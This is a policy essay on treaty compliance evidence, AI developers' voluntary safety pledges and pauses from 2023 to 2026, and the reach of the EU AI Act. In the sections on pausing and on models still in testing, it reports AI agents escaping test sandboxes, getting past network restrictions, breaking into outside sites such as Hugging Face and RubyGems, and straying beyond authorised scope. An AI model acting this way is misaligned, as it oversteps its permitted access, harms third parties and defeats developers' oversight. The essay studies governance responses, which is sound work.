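Cold War arms control fits the argument of Downs and colleagues. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. When governments wanted deeper cooperation on trade and within Europe, they strengthened enforcement. But depth is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues counted the ozone treaty as shallow, which fits the early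 American cuts better than it fits what India and China did later. The START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent without penalties, but they discount it because the Soviet system had collapsed. That is reasonable, but it leaves very few deep arms treaties to test the theory on.

They also disputed the claim that states seldom cheat on purpose. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which the main naval powers signed in 1922, Japan built a cruiser 20 per cent larger than it had announced, and neither clearer wording nor technical help would have prevented that. Their example of two American aircraft carriers is weaker. The ships weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, but the United States relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. This looks more like the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes described.

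Both theories help to explain what happened with oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged at least three times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would no longer mix with oil. The tanks were expensive, but compliance was almost perfect. Choosing a visible rule clearly helped, because an inspector in port can see a tank, whereas a discharge in mid-ocean may have no witnesses. Ports could also detain a ship that lacked the required certificate without organising a coalition of governments, and detention cost the ship's operator about $20,000 a day.

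The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution fits Chayes and Chayes's explanation of noncompliance less well. Its wording was clear, its parties had enough time, and states with greater political capacity did not comply better. Assistance does seem to affect whether states join treaties. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that offers of assistance substantially increased participation, though a state that joins for the money may still fail to comply.

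### The largest comparison

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the statistical research on treaties of every kind. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's account in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders). Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, co-author Mathieu Poirier says in *Do International Treaties Work?* (Nautilus), and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

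The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic to compare them, as Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. A Z-statistic is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If one treaty raises trade by 10 per cent with a standard error of 5, its Z is 2. If another raises trade by 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.25, its Z is 4, although its effect is ten times smaller. The method is therefore better at showing whether treaties in a field have a consistent effect than how large that effect is.

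Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance had consistently positive effects, but they found no significant benefit in the other five fields. They also tested four features of treaty design outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, but enforcement did. They defined enforcement as the power of a court, committee or other legal authority to impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. The study's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had defined it more broadly, to include "naming and shaming".

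The finding on enforcement supports Downs and colleagues, but it rests on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the numbers:

| Field | Treaties | With enforcement | Effect across the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Positive |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | None detected |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | None detected |

Outside trade and finance, only two of the 33 treaties had enforcement, and both were environmental. If those two did better than the rest, the reason could be their penalties, their subject or something else about them. Poirier and Hoffman advise governments that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, but two treaties are too few to support such firm advice.

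Trade and finance treaties also worked whether or not they had formal enforcement. This seems to favour Chayes and Chayes, but these treaties may have been enforced informally. A government whose partner raises tariffs, for example, can raise its own without asking a court. Downs and colleagues expected the most effective penalties to be informal, and a study that codes treaty texts would miss them.

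The harmful effects that Hoffman and colleagues report are even less certain. They link the Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour, but every UN member except the United States has joined it, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members. One study found that governments were less likely to torture a year after signing the Convention against Torture, while another found that joining made torture more likely. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards because they expect no consequences for breaking them.

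Negotiations among fewer countries produced better results, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. Members of a small group can watch each other more closely, but they are also more likely to be governments that already agree.

### Who signs in the first place

Selection bias is the error of crediting a treaty with differences between states that led some of them to join it. Suppose 50 countries keep their markets open in nine years out of ten and another 50 do so in four years out of ten. If only the first 50 sign a free-trade treaty, signatories will keep their markets open 50 percentage points more often than non-signatories, even if the treaty changes nothing. Selection bias can also make a treaty look less effective than it is, as when dictators sign a human rights treaty to improve their image.

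Political scientists have tested whether Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement changes how governments behave. A member that accepts the article gives up restrictions on payments for current transactions, such as buying imports. Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. In 2005 Jana von Stein asked whether the article constrained governments or whether those that wanted restrictions just didn't accept it. She modelled the decision to accept together with later behaviour and estimated an effect of only 13 percentage points.

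Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the gap came from other choices in von Stein's model, especially how she allowed for the time since a country's last restriction. Using her model, they estimated an effect of 16 points for countries one year past their last restriction if they assumed no selection bias, and 13 points if they allowed for it. The 13-point estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. For countries two years past a restriction, both estimates fell to about 2 points or less.

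Simmons and Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and found an effect close to Simmons's original figure. But this method, called matching, corrects only for measured differences, which do not include a government's private intention to comply. The dispute leaves the size of the effect uncertain, though none of these estimates implies that the article made governments less likely to comply.

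Screening is also useful to a treaty partner. Simmons and Hopkins point out that ratification takes political effort, so it helps partners identify governments that mean to comply. If those governments later face a temptation they did not foresee, their public promise gives them a reason to resist it. Some governments also change their behaviour before they sign so that they can keep their promise. This could partly explain why Hoffman and colleagues found larger effects at signing than at ratification, and none when treaties entered into force. They think the negotiations themselves may persuade governments to change.

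### Measuring authority and counting exits

Hooghe, Marks and their co-authors scored delegation and pooling in 76 international organisations for the years 1950 to 2010. Researchers can use the scores to compare, for example, a regional trade court with a health agency. But the scores are based on written rules, which can stay the same when an organisation loses power in practice. The WTO's rules on appeals were the same in 2026 as in 2018, although by 2026 its appeal court had no judges.

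In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year across all of them. States left more often when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, when the organisation had fewer democracies among its members, and when important members had already left. An important member's exit can therefore weaken a body further by prompting others to leave. Nationalist governments were not the main explanation for withdrawals.

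The United States has since left organisations much faster. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization. The withdrawal took effect a year later, with about $260 million in US dues unpaid. Argentina announced within weeks of the order that it would leave too. In July 2025 the United States said it would leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, at the end of 2026. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies, including the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

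The number of bodies, 66, is about a third of the number of withdrawals von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had counted since 1945, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Thirty-one of the 66 belong to the UN system, and many of those are offices or programmes that a UN member can stop funding or attending but can't formally leave. The United States also kept its seat on the Security Council and its membership of the WTO, where it can block decisions it dislikes. Counts of withdrawals don't include this kind of obstruction, which damaged the WTO's appeal court far more than an American departure would have.

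### Agreements on a fast-moving strategic technology

Little of this evidence applies directly to a treaty limiting a technology that could quickly change the balance of power. None of the security treaties that Hoffman and colleagues analysed had enforcement, so their data can't show whether penalties would help there. Treaties that governments considered too risky to sign are missing from the evidence. If rivals avoid deep limits on strategic technologies because they can't enforce them, as Downs and colleagues would predict, researchers can learn little from existing treaties about how well such limits would hold.

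A treaty's effect on average behaviour may also be the wrong measure. A human rights treaty does a great deal of good if it improves conduct in 90 of 100 states, but a ban on a decisive weapon can fail because one capable state breaks it. Researchers also often measure behaviour year by year. That is enough for payment restrictions that a government can lift later, but it would be too slow for an AI agreement if a developer could gain a lasting advantage within months.

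New technology can also make a limit obsolete without anyone breaking it. SALT I froze launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides went on adding warheads. A dataset showing perfect compliance would hide that failure. Chayes and Chayes recommend letting a treaty body interpret the rules or change technical annexes by vote, much as the parties to the ozone treaty can tighten its limits. But if a change would end one side's lead, that side has a strong reason to refuse it or leave the treaty, and we can't tell from treaties on slower-moving subjects how often that would happen.

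## Joint commitments by AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made several joint promises since 2023, but no organisation has the power to enforce any of them. The companies made most of these promises to governments, at events the governments arranged. When circumstances changed, each company decided for itself what its promise still required.

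The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, is the closest thing AI developers have to a trade association. Amazon and Meta joined the next year, but xAI and the Chinese developers did not. The Forum publishes recommended practices for testing models and helps to fund safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum can announce positions its members already agree on, but it has no published power to inspect them, grade them or stop them from releasing a model. By contrast, nuclear utilities let the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspect and grade them, and an insurer and a regulator took its grades into account.

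### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. As O'Brien and Miller reported, they promised security testing, partly by independent experts, ways to report vulnerabilities, and digital watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated images. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

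*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored what each company had made public against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, the eight that joined in September averaged about 45 per cent, and Apple scored 13 per cent. Some of the later signatories mostly built on other companies' models, so parts of the rubric fitted them badly.

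Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. They may still have guarded their weights well, because a company that keeps its security secret scores the same as one that has none. But outsiders couldn't tell, so they had little reason to rely on the promise.

The pledges also depended on an administration that would soon leave office. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all sixteen companies whether they would keep their commitments, and only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. FedScoop also doubted that the pledge was the only reason for the companies' actions. A company may promise what it was going to do anyway, a selection problem that also arises in studies of treaties.

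At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu, made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, stating which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models from posing them. If it could not do this for a model, it would not develop or deploy that model. Four more companies signed later. Anthropic welcomed the commitments in a statement on the Paris summit but added that governments needed to enforce the transparency of such plans.

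By late 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. The scores measure the quality of the written frameworks, not whether companies follow them.

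Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety information on the model weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

### A promise that depends on rivals

In its own Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now expects to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. It also publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and separately lists the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

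Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to study the strongest models. It also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a company probably could not reach the highest levels of security without government help.

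Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The new condition also removes the promise in a close race, when Anthropic has no significant lead. The promise would matter most then, because that is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

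In Schelling's example, the house buyer's commitment was weak if the seller could persuade a third person to cancel the bet. Anthropic had in effect made the bet with itself, so it could cancel at any time. A defender could reply that the old promise meant little if the company would have abandoned it under pressure, and that saying so in advance was more honest. In April 2025 OpenAI had also reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

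Suppose two rival companies each promise to pause if the other does. If neither pauses, both have still kept their promises. For both to pause, somebody has to set a date on which they will stop and then check that they have.

In a later essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still promised that the company would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to recognise that point and act on it.

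### Pausing alone

When Anthropic changed its policy, the newsletter Transformer ran an article titled *The end of voluntary pauses*. Several companies paused voluntarily within months, though mostly for reasons unrelated to their joint pledges. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as the first confirmed case of a leading developer losing control of a model it was testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

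OpenAI gave details of its pauses in August and September, and Anthropic described its own in a post of 31 August:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in added safeguards |
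| Anthropic, summer | Cyber tests by outside organisations, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |

The September pause followed another incident, in which an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

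These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, since its agents had broken into another company and could do so again. Most of the pauses with a known end lasted weeks, which sets a developer back far less than the year or two that some researchers want for safety work. Each company also chose what to stop and when it was safe to resume, and its rivals could keep training in the meantime.

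### Slowing down together

An open letter in March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. No major developer stopped, and Musk, who signed the letter, incorporated xAI the same month.

In the next large letter, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development in case it became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wanted the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Employees can't commit their employers, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (thezvi,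 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Their endorsement did not include a promise to use the tools.

Alaga and Schuett had set out how a joint pause might work in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They then study the danger and resume only once they have met safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions:

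1. Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
2. Developers agree in advance to pause under stated conditions.
3. One auditor tests models from several developers, who agree to pause if any model fails.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's pauses were voluntary, but its rivals did not join in. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed going further in three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

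Anthropic committed only to the first step of the three-step plan. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters but says President Trump refused a slowdown.

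Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His position is coherent, since a company can hold back a dangerous product without waiting for its rivals, but it doesn't help a company that wants to delay and fears losing customers if it does. Because Meta was unwilling, any limit on the pace of progress would have left out at least one large American developer.

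Embedded evaluators could make a joint limit easier to sustain because they would notice a breach sooner. In the repeated game with monthly rounds, a pact requires *d* to be at least 0.89 if a secret training run goes unnoticed for six months. If an evaluator reports the run to the other companies within a month, 0.5 is enough. The evaluators would have to see the training itself and be free to tell the company's rivals about it. According to thezvi, the companies have so far given evaluators less access than an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

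The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that the plan would protect large companies from newcomers who can't afford to comply with heavy regulation. It also questions the evaluators' independence, claiming that METR receives money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The first objection applies somewhat to rules that cover every developer, but less to rules that cover only the few that can afford to train frontier models. A reasonable answer to the second would be to use an evaluator that several rivals had to accept or that a government appointed.

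### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with Musk for xAI, by then part of his company SpaceX, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Each company is to have four layers of control:

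1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that somebody corrects the problems.

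The Accord's strongest wording comes near the end, where the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But the Accord starts from the principle that each company is responsible for its own technology. The companies will meet to set standards, but they do not promise to check or penalise one another, or to slow down or pause. Zuckerberg, who called the Accord "a significant positive step", could therefore sign it without giving up his objection to a joint slowdown.

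Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that the accord's six signatories purport to speak for every company that trains or deploys frontier models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the pledges of 2023 and 2024.

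Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, it has no legal force, imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test. The companies need not publish the results, so a company could receive a damning audit without the public or its rivals learning of it. AP reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before. Downs and colleagues would call such an agreement shallow, and high compliance with it would be weak evidence that pledges work.

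The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. The White House statement after the meeting, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), set four goals in noticeably different terms:

| Date | Step | How firmly the companies promised it |
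|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls on models | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "will aim" |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reported these as firm deadlines. They are an improvement, because outsiders can at least see whether a company has announced a roadmap by December 31. But the roadmap is only a plan for the controls, and each company can decide when to finish them. The standards due in January are internal too, so the six companies could meet the deadline with different standards, some of them very low.

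### What could give a pledge force

A public promise can become legally enforceable if it misleads people. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for a deceptive statement that would matter to a reasonable customer. It normally can't fine a company for the first such statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

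In October 2026 Crowell & Moring listed the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and state attorneys general among the regulators that were investigating alleged harms from AI more and more aggressively. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four officials who run the task force that oversees federal AI policy. This gives the companies a reason to take its deadlines seriously, but might also make the FTC reluctant to challenge an accord that the president has praised.

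Deception law punishes false statements but does not oblige a company to keep a promise indefinitely. A company that sincerely promised to pause and later openly withdrew that promise, as Anthropic did, has probably deceived nobody. A promise that a company "will aim" to do something is also hard to prove false. Investors may have a stronger claim than customers. Anthropic has filed a confidential draft prospectus for a possible sale of shares. If the sale goes ahead, shareholders could sue over misleading statements in the final prospectus. The risk of such lawsuits encourages companies to be honest, but also to promise less.

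California has gone further by attaching penalties to a company's own safety plan. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers of these models must publish a safety framework and follow it if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in that much every 26 minutes, so the publicity of a lawsuit may deter it more than the fine.

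A developer can rewrite its California framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its stricter promises out of the framework. Anthropic wrote a separate document for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi sees this as evidence that a company may give regulators one plan and work from another. California therefore penalizes a company for secretly breaking its written plan, but the company can openly weaken that plan with few consequences.

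New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Violators face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois requires safety audits, and in autumn 2026 California adopted a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. These audit laws could supply an enforceable duty to undergo an audit and a public test of auditors' fitness, both of which the Accord lacks.

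In October 2026, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with similar requirements on risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. Such a law could strengthen the state rules or replace them with weaker ones. Amodei argued in his later essay that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

None of these laws lets competitors agree to slow down, and antitrust law may forbid it. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over their alleged coordination on "pacing". Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Holland & Knight warn that existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, only partly protect such agreements. They advise companies to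 involve the government and suggest that Congress may need to create a new exemption. They also mention directors' duties to their own company, so shareholders, as well as antitrust authorities, may challenge a chief executive who agrees to a costly pause.

Amodei thinks the most effective method is to regulate all American frontier developers, because regulation would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. It would bind Meta, for example, whether or not Zuckerberg wanted to slow down. It would also remove much of the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves. But American regulation would constrain developers in other countries much less, and a company that fears a foreign rival would still have a reason to oppose it.

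## Borders and AI: the reach of the EU AI Act

Jurisdiction consists of three powers: making rules, judging cases, and enforcing the result by seizing property, arresting people or switching off machines. Borders limit enforcement strictly and the other two powers much less, so a government can write AI rules for foreign companies but can't send its police abroad to enforce them. The EU AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, but the Union's ability to make them comply depends mostly on how much they have to lose there.

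### The *Lotus* and the effects doctrine

In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship in the Aegean, outside any country's waters, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch, and sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that Turkey had no right to try him for what he had done on a French ship. In 1927 the judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

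The Court held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission, such as a treaty. But a state may apply its laws to events abroad and try people for them at home, unless international law forbids it. Turkey could try Demons because the deaths happened on a Turkish ship, and it could arrest him because he had come to Constantinople. If the *Lotus* had sailed straight to France, Turkey could still have charged him, but it could not have arrested him there without permission.

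Governments have since narrowed this freedom. A 1958 convention allows only a ship's flag state or an officer's own state to prosecute the officer over a collision on the high seas. More generally, other governments now expect a state that regulates conduct abroad to show a real connection to that conduct, such as the nationality of those involved or harm at home.

Competition law relies heavily on harm at home to justify regulating conduct abroad. In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), an American appeals court held that foreign producers broke US law if they made an agreement abroad to restrict output that was intended to affect American imports and did affect them. Lawyers call this the effects doctrine. Other governments resented it, and in 1980 Britain passed a law that let ministers forbid British companies to comply with foreign orders based on it. The doctrine still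 spread, and in *Intel v Commission* (2017) the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the Union can apply its competition rules to conduct abroad with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in Europe.

The European Commission had already used its power over foreign companies in 2001, when it blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell. Both companies were American, and the US government had approved the deal. The Commission could not send officials to General Electric's head office in Connecticut, but both companies sold too much in Europe to defy it.

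A regulator has far less power over a company that has no property or sales in its territory. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," and American courts still generally refuse to collect foreign fines. Most American states do enforce foreign judgments for compensation, so a hospital that wins damages in Paris has a better chance of collecting them in California than a European regulator has of collecting a fine there.

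### Whom the AI Act covers

Under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union's market must follow the Act's rules wherever it is based. Such a model can do many different tasks, like the one behind a chatbot. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that companies build with models. These cover foreign providers and users of a system if its output is used in the Union. A recruitment firm in New York that ranks candidates with an AI system for an employer in Madrid falls under the Act even if the system never runs in Europe. An explanatory recital refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, but Article 2 does not mention intent, so a firm whose client forwards its work to Europe can't be sure whether the Act applies.

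The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. However, *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who post their work on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face, as conference authors routinely do, may become liable under it.

A foreign developer must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it offers a general-purpose model there. Under Article 54, the representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and responds to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must resign if it thinks the developer is breaking the rules. The Commission therefore has a contact in Europe, but fines for breaking the rules on models fall on the developer, not the representative.

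The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The risks include chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. Meta refused to sign in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

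### The Commission's powers and first requests

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself, through a software connection or by examining the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe.

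Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaking the rules, giving misleading information and refusing access to a model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. California's maximum penalty is far smaller. The Commission has shown that it will fine American technology companies. Most recently, in July 2026, it fined Google €890 million under a separate law on digital markets, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

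The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

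A request is an early step and does not imply a breach. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the office has about 125 staff, which is far too few in the view of Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' accounts of their models.

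### Models still in testing

The first major dispute is about models that have not gone on sale. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

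These break-ins happened during tests. Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, complain that this leaves Europeans unprotected from dangerous experiments. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replies that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

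Regnier's argument is strongest for a model that the developer sells in Europe, now or later. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. On that view, a company can't sell a model and disclaim what it did in the laboratory. The argument is much weaker for an internal model that is never sold. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as deliberate testing of a system for its intended purpose, which poorly describes an agent that escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply before release.

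The European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the AI Act required after its models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software. If a court decided that the Act's reporting duty did not cover testing, the Commission would have to rely on developers' own announcements, victims or the press to learn of similar escapes.

### A developer with nothing in Europe

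If a developer never offers its model in the Union and nobody there uses the output, the Act doesn't apply to it, even if the model is dangerous enough to harm Europeans. A developer with users in the Union but no money or staff there has to obey the Act, though it has little to fear from a fine.

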